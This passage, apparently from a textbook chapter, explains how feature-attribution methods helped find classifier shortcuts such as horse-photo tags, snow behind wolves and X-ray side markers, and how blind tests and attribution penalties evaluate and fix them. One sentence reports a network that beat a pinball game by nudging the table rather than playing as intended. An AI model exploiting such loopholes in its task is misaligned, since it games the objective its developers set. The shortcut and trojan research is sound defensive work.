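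Wang and colleagues propose a check for real data, where nobody knows the true process. The analyst trains many models that predict about equally well and compares their explanations. In the simulations, agreement between explanations was strongly related to their accuracy, especially for feature rankings, while agreement between predictions was less informative. The check could expose the problem with ad spend if some of the models relied on usage and upgrades instead. It would not help with discounts, because every accurate retention model would learn that customers with large discounts tend to leave, and the explanations would agree but still support the wrong advice.

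Wang and colleagues would therefore use SHAP and LIME to generate hypotheses but not to confirm them. One hypothesis from the retention plots is that discounts drive customers away, which a company could test by assigning discounts at random. The test would need several thousand customers because the true effect is small. For a customer with a 30% chance of renewing, the largest discount in the simulation, just under 50%, would raise that chance to only about 34%.

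## Shortcuts that attribution helped to find: horses, wolves and chest X-rays

Feature attribution has worked best as a source of hypotheses about shortcuts. In three well-known investigations from 2016 to 2021, researchers used explanations to see which parts of an image a classifier might be relying on. They also had evidence independent of the explanations, from edited images, images collected elsewhere, or having built the fault themselves.

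Researchers often call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, Hans was responding to subtle facial expressions, and he could not answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hiding the face tested this explanation, which someone might have guessed by watching where Hans looked.

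### A source tag on photographs of horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds a statistical summary of small image patches to a linear model. The two recognised horses about equally well. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse pictures above the rest, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

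The researchers drew heat maps for both with LRP, which passes the class score back towards the pixels. The network's maps were bright on the horse and rider. For some photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's maps were brightest in the lower left corner, over a small copyright tag that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag because they came from the same online collection of horse pictures. The benchmark had been widely used for years, apparently without anyone noticing. Accuracy tests could not expose the problem because the test photographs had the tags too.

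To check what the maps suggested, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse.

As with the smoke alarm, removing the tag would have changed nothing if something else in the picture had been enough to make the classifier answer "horse". The second edit, adding the tag, shows that the tag can produce that answer for a picture without a horse.

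The Fisher vector classifier probably learned this shortcut easily because it summarises eight areas of the image separately, including each quarter. A mark that is always in the same corner therefore gives the linear model a simple signal. The classifier also recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture, and it labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

### Sorting heat maps into groups

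The researchers had found the tag by looking at individual maps, which takes too long for a large dataset. They therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups so that a person only has to look at a few from each.

SpRAy starts by computing a heat map for every image in a class and shrinking it, in this case to a grid of 20 by 20 values. It then links each map to the maps most similar to it. Let wᵢⱼ be 1 if maps i and j have a link and 0 otherwise. Let W be the matrix of these values, and let D be the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links. The method computes the eigenvalues of

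L = D − W

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. This follows from the identity

vᵀLv = ½ Σ wᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)², summed over all i and j

The sum is zero only if v has the same value on linked maps. If all the maps are connected, v must be constant. If they form separate groups, v can have a different value on each group, so each additional group adds another independent solution.

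Real groups usually have some links between them, so SpRAy looks for eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. Suppose two maps highlight a tag and two highlight a horse. The maps in each pair have a link of strength 1, and a single link of strength 0.1 connects the two pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.095, 2 and about 2.1. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups.

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and fourth values. The researchers identified four strategies among the groups: detecting a horse and rider, hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide ones. Grouping the photographs themselves sorted them by scene and colour and did not reveal the tag, which covers few pixels. The maps worked better because they leave out most of what the classifier ignores.

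Finding the tag again was a useful check of SpRAy, but the researchers already knew about it. The neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two classifiers, provided a better demonstration. SpRAy separated out a small group of aeroplane maps that were bright along the top and bottom edges of the image, a pattern the researchers had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes.

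The edges came from making the photographs square, as the network requires. The researchers had filled the space around each photograph by repeating its border pixels, which creates smooth blue bands when an aeroplane is in a clear sky. To test whether the bands mattered, they filled the space in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, and sky-blue filling lowered it much less. In photographs without aeroplanes, smooth bands of a suitable colour raised the score, especially when placed above and below the picture. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, so this shortcut was less serious than the horse tag.

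In the same year, Sixt and colleagues showed that common forms of LRP produce maps that hardly depend on a network's later layers. This is a strong objection to relying on the maps alone. The tests with different fillings used only the network's outputs, so their results hold even if LRP, which suggested the tests, is flawed.

One of the paper's conclusions has less support. Both classifiers were better at recognising horses in pictures with hurdles. The maps suggested that the Fisher vector classifier was using the hurdles, while the network was responding to horses and riders seen from the front in mid-jump. This plausibly explains the shared pattern, but the maps are the only evidence for the network's part. Erasing the hurdles and running the network again would test it directly.

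### Snow behind the wolves

In their 2016 paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a faulty classifier to see whether explanations would help people notice the fault. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

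The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky on snow as a wolf. The researchers asked the students whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. The researchers then showed the same photographs with LIME explanations, which marked the image patches behind each prediction, and repeated the questions. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned the snow or background.

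| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, and the researchers knew the correct answer because they had planted the fault. But 12 students had suspected the snow before they saw any explanation, helped by two well-chosen examples of the classifier's mistakes. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the improvement could come from having another chance to think. And because all the students judged a bad classifier, the fall in trust doesn't show that explanations help people tell bad classifiers from good ones.

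Another experiment in the same paper addresses that last problem. It compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on words from message headers with a version trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words. The faulty version was more accurate on held-out messages, at 94.0% compared with 88.6%. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested both versions on web pages they had collected, 819 about atheism and 819 about Christianity. On these pages the faulty version was only 57.3% accurate, compared with 69.0% for the cleaned one.

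People recruited online, who were not machine-learning experts, compared explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. Each person saw explanations for a handful of messages, and 100 people took part in each condition. They were good at identifying the better classifier in every condition, although the worse one scored higher on the usual accuracy test. They did even better when software chose messages whose explanations together covered the most influential words than when it chose messages at random.

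The experiment compared LIME with a much simpler method, which removed the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changed. LIME gave better results, but the simpler method's explanations also helped, so much of the benefit came from showing people which words mattered at all.

### Markers and shoulders on chest X-rays

During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected that these models relied on a shortcut because of how the training data was assembled. The figures here are from the preprint, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2021.

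Many of the models' training sets took positive images from one source and negative images from another. The researchers recreated this situation with 408 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection, which came largely from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital. In this setup, which they called near worst-case confounding, any consistent difference between the two sources, even in the lettering on the images, would predict the diagnosis perfectly. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek explained that such confounding lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

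The team could not simply download the published models. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers tended to share instructions for building a model instead of the trained model, and that the same instructions can produce different models. The team therefore designed a representative network and trained hundreds of variations.

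DeGrave and colleagues first tested their networks on X-rays from elsewhere, using a second dataset they assembled from hospitals in one region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. They report AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the training sources. On the other dataset, the AUC fell to 0.76 for networks trained on one dataset and 0.70 for networks trained on the other. The networks therefore lost roughly half or slightly more of their advantage over guessing.

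A drop like this can have causes other than shortcuts. The models might have been too complex, but simpler ones did not generalise better. The COVID-19 images taken from papers might also have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. That left shortcuts as the best explanation, though the test did not identify them.

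To find out, DeGrave and colleagues drew saliency maps with Expected Gradients, which averages IG scores over many baselines. Their baselines were X-rays without COVID-19 from the training data. Some maps highlighted the lungs, where the disease should be visible. Others highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, arrows added to the image, or the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. These letters had different styles in the positive and negative sources.

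The researchers wrote that methods like Expected Gradients are guaranteed to give importance to important pixels. This claim is too strong, because Expected Gradients is complete and linear, so the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues applies to it. High attribution on a marker was a good reason to investigate, but low attribution elsewhere would not have shown that the model ignored the rest of the image.

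A map also shows which parts of an image matter, but not what about them matters. To find that out, the researchers used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to alter images until a second network can't distinguish them from real ones. They trained it to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, and required that converting an image and then converting it back should recover the original. The GAN changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but it also often added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

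These changes show how the two sets of images differ, but not necessarily what the classifiers use. The researchers therefore gave the altered images to their classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the opposite class. They concluded that the GAN had changed most of the features the classifiers relied on. The result shows only that the changes together were enough to reverse the prediction, and some of them may have made no difference.

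Manual edits could test one feature at a time. The researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a predicted probability of about one in a million to almost one half. The positive image's log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of almost 99%. The marker therefore had a large effect on both outputs, but the classifier must also have relied on other features to classify the second image as positive.

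Pasting anything into an X-ray may disturb a classifier, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. Their P-values imply that none of these lowered the positive image's output as much as the marker did, and that only four raised the negative image's output more. They then tested the shoulders, which tended to be higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray raised its log-odds by about 6.5, more than almost all random patches did, but the predicted probability was still below 1%.

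Testing a model at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex, and others to recognise whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient front to back or back to front. These networks had AUCs of about 0.95 or more even on the outside dataset. If men were more likely to test positive at both hospitals, for example, a COVID-19 model could use a patient's sex to score well at both. The maps and edits could therefore help find shortcuts that outside testing misses, as well as explain a known failure.

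### Why these faults could be found

A person can point to a horse tag, snow or a side marker in a picture, but other shortcuts are spread over the whole image. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* described models that were each built to detect one kind of shortcut. If such a detector can tell a dataset's positive X-rays from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A classifier that relied on sharpness might produce an attribution map that highlights ribs and lung edges, which would look like sensible medical evidence.

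The viewer must also be able to recognise the highlighted feature as wrong. A copyright tag is obviously not part of a horse, but the diaphragm and the outline of the heart are harder to judge. DeGrave and colleagues regarded them as suspicious because radiologists do not routinely use them to assess COVID-19, and thought they probably reflected how patients were positioned. But a useful sign that radiologists have overlooked would look the same on an attribution map.

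Whether a model's strategy is a flaw sometimes depends on what the model is for. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that scored better than humans at a pinball video game. Its attribution maps did not highlight the flippers, and recordings of the games showed that the network kept the ball in play by nudging the table instead. Nudging works well in the video game, but a real pinball machine would soon register a tilt and end the turn.

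Comparing many maps made the faults easier to recognise, because a corner that is bright in many images is less likely to be an accident than one that is bright in a single image. In two of the three investigations, the researchers had a good idea of what to look for. Ribeiro and colleagues had built the snow shortcut into the training data themselves, and the design of the COVID-19 datasets gave DeGrave and colleagues a reason to look for differences between sources. The aeroplane borders are the clearest example of attribution exposing a fault that nobody had suspected.

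These successes don't show how often attribution finds a fault, because a team that sees nothing unusual in its maps has little to publish, whether or not the model is sound. Estimating a success rate requires experiments in which people examine both faulty and sound models without knowing which is which.

The COVID-19 investigation also suggests looking for shortcuts before training. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that each hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases, and that improving the data had mattered far more than changing the network's design. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) takes the same approach, using software to check large X-ray collections and select a subset for people to review. Someone who notices that only the positive images contain arrows can deal with the arrows without a heat map.

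## A blind test with faulty X-ray models

Heat maps can miss a shortcut that a model uses, or point to one that it doesn't use. The teams that found the horse tag and the X-ray markers could not say how often either error happens. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied both errors in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some models to rely on a shortcut and others to ignore it, compared the explanations, and asked people which models they would deploy.

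### Models with a planted shortcut

Some networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, in five stages from infancy to post-puberty. Others graded arthritis in knee X-rays on a five-step scale, and others identified ten breeds of dog. To plant a shortcut, the researchers added a signal to the training images of a single class. The signal was a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the bone-age data, for example, only the pre-puberty hands carried the tag.

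A network may not use a signal just because the data contains it, so the researchers tested each network directly with a spurious score. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the linked class c. They then added the signal and counted how many images moved into that class:

score = P( prediction with the signal = c, given that the prediction without it ≠ c )

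If pasting the tag onto 100 such hands makes the model classify 90 of them as pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. Models counted as faulty if they scored above 0.85, and as sound if they scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

The researchers drew heat maps with the plain gradient, IG, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad. They compared the maps using SSIM, the patch-by-patch measure from the randomisation tests, on which identical maps score 1. They counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

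A user who suspects the tag can look at images that contain it. The known-signal measure therefore compares a faulty model's map of a tagged image with the "true" explanation, a map that marks only the tag. One of the false-alarm measures makes the same comparison for a sound model, whose map should look different from the "true" explanation. For unknown signals, the researchers assumed that the user has only untagged images. They compared the faulty model's maps of these images with a sound model's maps, because a user would have no reason to suspect a faulty model whose maps look normal.

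The table gives the results for the tag on bone age.

| Method | Known signal: faulty model's map and true explanation | False alarm: sound model's map and true explanation | Unknown signal: faulty and sound models' maps, no tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| IG | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

All four methods marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they also marked it, less strongly, when the model ignored it. The difference was smaller on some other tasks. For knees, SmoothGrad scored 0.49 with faulty models and 0.48 with sound ones. For dogs, the plain gradient scored higher with sound models (0.76) than with faulty ones (0.71), so a highlighted tag on a dog photograph was no evidence that the model used it.

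Guided Backpropagation had the highest known-signal score on every task and also the highest false-alarm score. It tends to redraw parts of the image, which probably explains both results, because a printed tag has sharp edges.

Some of the false alarms may be partly correct. A model counts as sound if the tag rarely changes its predicted class, but the tag could still shift its output a little. The "true" explanation is also an assumption. A spurious score above 0.85 shows that the tag is usually enough to change the prediction, but not that the model ignores the bones, so a map that marked both the tag and the bones might be right and still lose points.

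The unknown-signal results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal the tag when the images lack it. Yet for three of the methods the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's own scale and should mean that the faulty model's maps looked different. Whether that difference is a warning sign depends on how much the maps of two sound models differ when training starts from different random weights, which the paper does not measure. An engineer who has received only one model cannot even check for a difference, because there are no maps from a sound model to compare.

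The heat maps failed on blur even when the test images contained it. Known-signal scores were 0.13 to 0.21 for bone age, and no method scored above 0.35 on any task. These figures come from an appendix table. Another table that appears to report the same comparison gives 0.49 to 0.92 for bone age, so the size of the failure is uncertain. But even a perfect map would only have marked the background, without showing that the blur mattered.

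### What image similarity leaves out

A map's SSIM score rises when it is blank in the same places as the true explanation. If a tag touches 10% of the patches in an image, a blank map matches the true explanation in the other 90% and scores about 0.9, even though it misses the tag. The absolute scores are therefore not very informative. Comparing a faulty model with a sound one on the same images is more useful, because the blank area is the same for both.

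An earlier set of experiments shows how much the choice of reference map matters. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, with every bird against sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network could tell empty sky from empty bamboo forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with a mask of the background and found similarities of 0.78 to 0.98, which suggests that all the methods detected the shortcut.

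That mask, however, was weighted by each method's own map of the empty background, so the score partly measured how similar a method's own maps were to each other. With a mask that marked all of the background equally, 13 of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The score for VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of an image, fell from 0.98 to 0.075.

SSIM can also be high for maps that rank the importance of pixels very differently. The 2020 experiments compared gradient maps of clothing images from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The maps had an SSIM of 0.70, but the rank correlation between their pixel scores was 0.001.

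The same experiments covered faults other than shortcuts. The researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label and trained a network on them. For a mislabelled image, this network's map was nearly the same as the map from a network trained with the correct label, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99, so the maps would have given little help to a person looking for labelling errors. Networks with re-initialised weights gave the same result as in the randomisation tests.

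### Would people deploy the model?

A similarity score can't show what a person would notice, so the 2022 experiment also included 200 participants. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and about a quarter were unfamiliar with the field. They judged dog-breed classifiers rather than X-ray models, and rated how likely they were to recommend deploying each one, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals.

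Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad heat maps, a list of the training images that most influenced the prediction, or results from TCAV, a method that tests concepts supplied by the user. To test the concept "hospital tag", the user collects pictures with tags, and TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates them from other pictures. It then checks whether moving the activations in that direction raises the score for a class.

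The table shows the median ratings.

| Participants saw | Not warned: sound model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: sound model | Warned: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw only the faulty model's predictions favored deploying it, giving it a median rating of 4. Heat maps lowered the median to 3, the middle of the scale, but the drop was statistically significant only among people who had not been warned. The median fell below 3 only among warned participants who saw concept scores.

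The median ratings don't clearly support Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that only the concept scores were effective, and only with a warning. Participants shown heat maps and those shown concept scores both rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, with or without a warning. The warning lowered the concept group's ratings of both models by one point, bringing the faulty model's rating to 2. Warned participants who saw only predictions rated the faulty model above the sound one, so a one-point difference on this scale can arise without any useful information.

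A deployment rating also combines several judgements. Someone who notices the tag but thinks it harmless might give a 4, and someone who distrusts all neural networks might give a 2 without noticing anything. A cautious tester who gives a 3 and asks for more tests may be acting sensibly. Many people could spot a fault and still not reject the model, so counting how many mention the shortcut, as Ribeiro and colleagues did in the wolf experiment, measures detection more directly.

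A 54-person study from the 2020 experiments suggests that this happens. Participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog classifiers and used the same five-point scale. The median rating was 2 for the model that relied on backgrounds and 4 for a normal model, both with gradient maps and with SmoothGrad. With IG, the median was 3 for both models. Most participants said that the faulty model's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it.

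Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on the predictions when they can't judge the answers themselves. A shortcut also removes this clue, because the model's predictions are correct as long as the shortcut is present.

### Faults that the model has to use

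In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) objected to the reference maps in the 2020 experiments. They trained a network on the birds and dogs and found that it could reach high accuracy using the animal alone, the background alone, or both, so a correct map would not necessarily mark only the background. They made a related objection to an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which had found some methods more likely than others to overstate a feature's importance.

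Their solution was to make everything except the planted feature useless. They photographed nothing themselves but collected 1,200 pictures of each of several bird species, paired species that are easily confused, and assigned the two labels at random. They then altered every image with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark, blurring it or changing its brightness. If each image keeps its original label with probability r and otherwise gets the other one, a network that ignores the alteration can expect an accuracy of at most

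max(r, 1 − r)

With random labels r is ½, so a network that is right more than 95% of the time must be using the alteration. The researchers trained 100 networks, of which 70% passed that mark. For these they calculated the share of the attribution that fell inside the region R where the alteration could appear:

share = Σ |φᵢ| over pixels in R / Σ |φᵢ| over all pixels

The share of attribution inside the region should be close to 100%. SHAP did best of the five methods, averaging 69%. The region covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have averaged 40%. These averages imply that a typical pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside, which a viewer might well notice. But the results depended strongly on the type of alteration, and an engineer looking for an unknown shortcut does not know which type to expect.

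In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans in an ImageNet classifier. A trojan is a more deliberate kind of fault, in which a trigger makes a network give a particular wrong answer. For instance, a smiley-face patch made the classifier answer "bullfrog", and a real fork in the picture could make it answer "cicada". For the patches, they tested whether maps from 16 attribution methods matched the trigger's position in the image. Most of the methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

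The researchers were more interested in tools that need no images of the trigger. These tools instead generate pictures that push the network towards a chosen answer. The researchers showed the output of nine of them to 1,000 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single tool brought the average success rate above 50%. None worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole image.

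Casper and colleagues argue that these tools achieve more than attribution does, with less data. The tools do need less data, but their performance is hard to compare with attribution's because the tests were different. Attribution methods were scored by correlation with the position of a patch, and the tools by a multiple-choice survey. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that trojans create unusually strong associations and may be easier to find than real faults, and that failing this benchmark may not be strong evidence against a tool.

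### When the shortcut is missing from the image

The absence of a shortcut can affect a prediction. If only the positive images have a watermark, a network can label an image negative because the watermark is missing. Zhou and colleagues found that heat maps often marked a watermark's presence better than its absence. LIME, for example, can hide a watermark by switching off a patch of the image, but it can't add a missing one.

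In an example from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers planted a red patch in the training images, and the network later mistook a sheep without a patch for a cow. A Grad-CAM map of that photograph could not show the patch. The researchers then looked for the training image that had most influenced the prediction and the pixels in it that mattered, which revealed the patch. The 2022 guidance for this type of method was to start from a test image that contains the signal, but this result suggests that doing so is not always necessary.

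Heat maps can sometimes reveal a shortcut even in images that don't contain it. In a demonstration from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned to rely on a planted marker. On images without the marker, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map still fell on the marker's usual place 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a saliency map. An engineer who didn't know about the marker but saw the same empty spot light up in many images would have reason to investigate. A background blur wouldn't leave this clue because it has no usual place.

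### Judging one prediction at a time

People also use heat maps to decide whether to accept a single prediction. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this use with 320 lay participants. Each saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and said whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. A third of the photographs were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to fool the classifier.

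On ImageNet photographs, participants were right 72.4% of the time with confidence scores alone, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 76.1% with similar training images. On a harder set of dog breeds, the figures were 61.7%, 60.6% and 57.2%, so neither kind of explanation helped. In a follow-up with 11 machine-learning experts, the group shown similar images did better than the group shown Grad-CAM, but each group had only five or six people.

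Heat maps did better on unaltered ImageNet photographs. Weighted by how often each kind of photograph occurs, accuracy was 84.8% with confidence scores alone and up to 88.8% with a heat map. But the study also included maps from a program that marks the main object in a picture without using the classifier, and over the full set of photographs these helped about as much as the real attribution maps. Some of the benefit may therefore come from drawing attention to the object.

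Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether common automatic scores predict how useful a map is. These scores are higher the more a map overlaps a box that a person has drawn around the object. Their correlations with participants' accuracy were between −0.12 and 0.22, so a map can cover the object well without helping the user spot a wrong label.

More recent user studies measure different things. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether gradient maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. An explanation that makes people trust a faulty model can score well on such ratings. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 participants heat maps of pictures with at least two objects, without telling them which object each map was meant to explain. This tests whether a map is legible, which is necessary but not sufficient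 for finding a fault.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) reports a study closer to fault-finding. Participants marked which of the concepts used by two image classifiers seemed irrelevant, so that the researchers could remove them. The instructions described the wolf-and-snow shortcut, so these participants resembled the warned group in the 2022 study. None of the three designs tests whether people who expect no fault can tell a faulty model from a sound one.

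### Using a heat map to confirm a suspicion

According to the 2022 paper, a heat map can help confirm that a model relies on a visible signal if the practitioner already suspects that signal. The practitioner should draw the map for images that contain the signal, and for the class the signal is thought to predict. For the bone-age model, that means mapping the "pre-puberty" score on a tagged hand. A map of an untagged hand, or of the score for another class, does not properly test the suspicion. Concept scores similarly require the practitioner to think of the tag, collect pictures of it and test it against the right class.

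Before analysing the real model, Zhou and colleagues recommend training a model that is guaranteed to use a known feature and checking that the planned method highlights it. The false-alarm results are a reason to repeat the test with a model that ignores the feature, because a method that highlights the feature in both models can't show whether the real model uses it.

A practitioner who can add the suspected signal to an image can also calculate the spurious score, which the researchers used to sort their models. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) likewise tests suspected regions by intervening inside a trained model and checking whether its performance changes.

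## Repairing a skin-lesion classifier by penalising its attributions

Once a team has confirmed that a classifier relies on a shortcut, it can retrain the classifier so that the shortcut gets a low attribution score. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) tried this on a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. Their images, from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, show 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant lesions. About half of the benign photographs show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones do. A network trained in the usual way learned to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion was benign. In a clinic, a patch next to a malignant lesion could lead the network to miss the cancer.

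### The loss and the mask

Training adjusts a network's weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. An attribution penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the score of anything the network should ignore. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised the gradient:

loss = − Σ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ ( Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

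The first term is the usual classification loss, which is small when the network gives a high probability ŷ to the correct class of each image. In the second term, A is a mask supplied by a person, with value 1 for every pixel d that should be irrelevant in image n and 0 elsewhere. This term is large when the output is sensitive to a marked pixel. The last term, weight decay, penalises large weights θ. The researchers chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant pixels instead of enlarging those of relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

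One test of the penalty used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An unpenalised network was 55% accurate on the test images. With the squares masked, accuracy rose to about 96%, the level of a network trained on ordinary digits.

Rieger and colleagues kept this design but replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition, a method that splits a network's output into a part β due to a chosen group of features and a remainder. Their loss, which they call CDEP, is

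loss = − Σ yᵢₖ log f(xᵢ)ₖ + λ Σ | β(xᵢ, S) − target(xᵢ, S) |

where S is a group of features in image i, such as the pixels of a patch, and the target for a patch is zero. The change was partly practical. Penalising a gradient requires the gradient of a gradient, which more than doubles the memory needed. Contextual decomposition works in a single forward pass and allows a team to retrain only the last layers of an existing network, as the researchers did here with VGG-16.

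Either penalty needs a mask and a judgement that the masked region is irrelevant. Marking 20,000 photographs by hand would be expensive, so Rieger and colleagues wrote a program that divided each photograph into segments of similar colour and selected those that differed strongly from light skin. This rule can miss a patch close to light skin in colour, and it could mark the skin itself on a patient with dark skin. Relevance is easier to judge for a plaster than it was for the heart's outline on chest X-rays. The researchers warn that wrong or biased targets will produce a wrong and biased model.

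A team may not have to mask every image. Ross and colleagues trained a network on tiny synthetic images that two rules could classify equally well, and made it switch rules by annotating about 5% of the examples. Fifty annotated examples were enough when every training batch included some of them.

The gradient penalty can miss a model's reliance on a patch, as in the smoke alarm example. Suppose the output falls as the patch fades into view but is flat both when the patch is absent and when it is fully visible. The gradient is then zero on every training image, so the penalty is zero even though the patch still changes the prediction. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) penalises the score throughout a region around each training image instead of at the image alone. This makes such a solution harder to reach if the region is large enough to include the range where the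 output changes.

### Results with and without patches

The table gives the skin-lesion results, averaged over three training runs. AUC means the same as it did for the COVID-19 networks, and F1 combines the share of malignant lesions the network finds with the share of its malignant predictions that are correct.

| Training | AUC, test images without patches | F1, without patches | AUC, all test images | F1, all |
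|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Standard, patched images left out of training | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty (Ross and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best on every measure, but the margins were small. Leaving the patched images out of training, which requires knowing only whether each image has a patch, achieved about half of the improvement on images without patches. The remaining difference in AUC was 0.01, which is hard to distinguish from chance with three runs and standard deviations below 0.006 for AUC and 0.012 for F1.

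The gradient penalty made the network much worse, and Rieger and colleagues infer that penalising gradients makes it harder for a network to learn relevant features. The poor result may instead be due to their training settings. They report in a footnote that memory limits forced them to use small batches and a low learning rate, and that they could not search widely for good settings. On the digits with grey squares, where they ran both methods properly, the gradient penalty reached 99.0% and CDEP 97.2%, compared with 60.1% for standard training.

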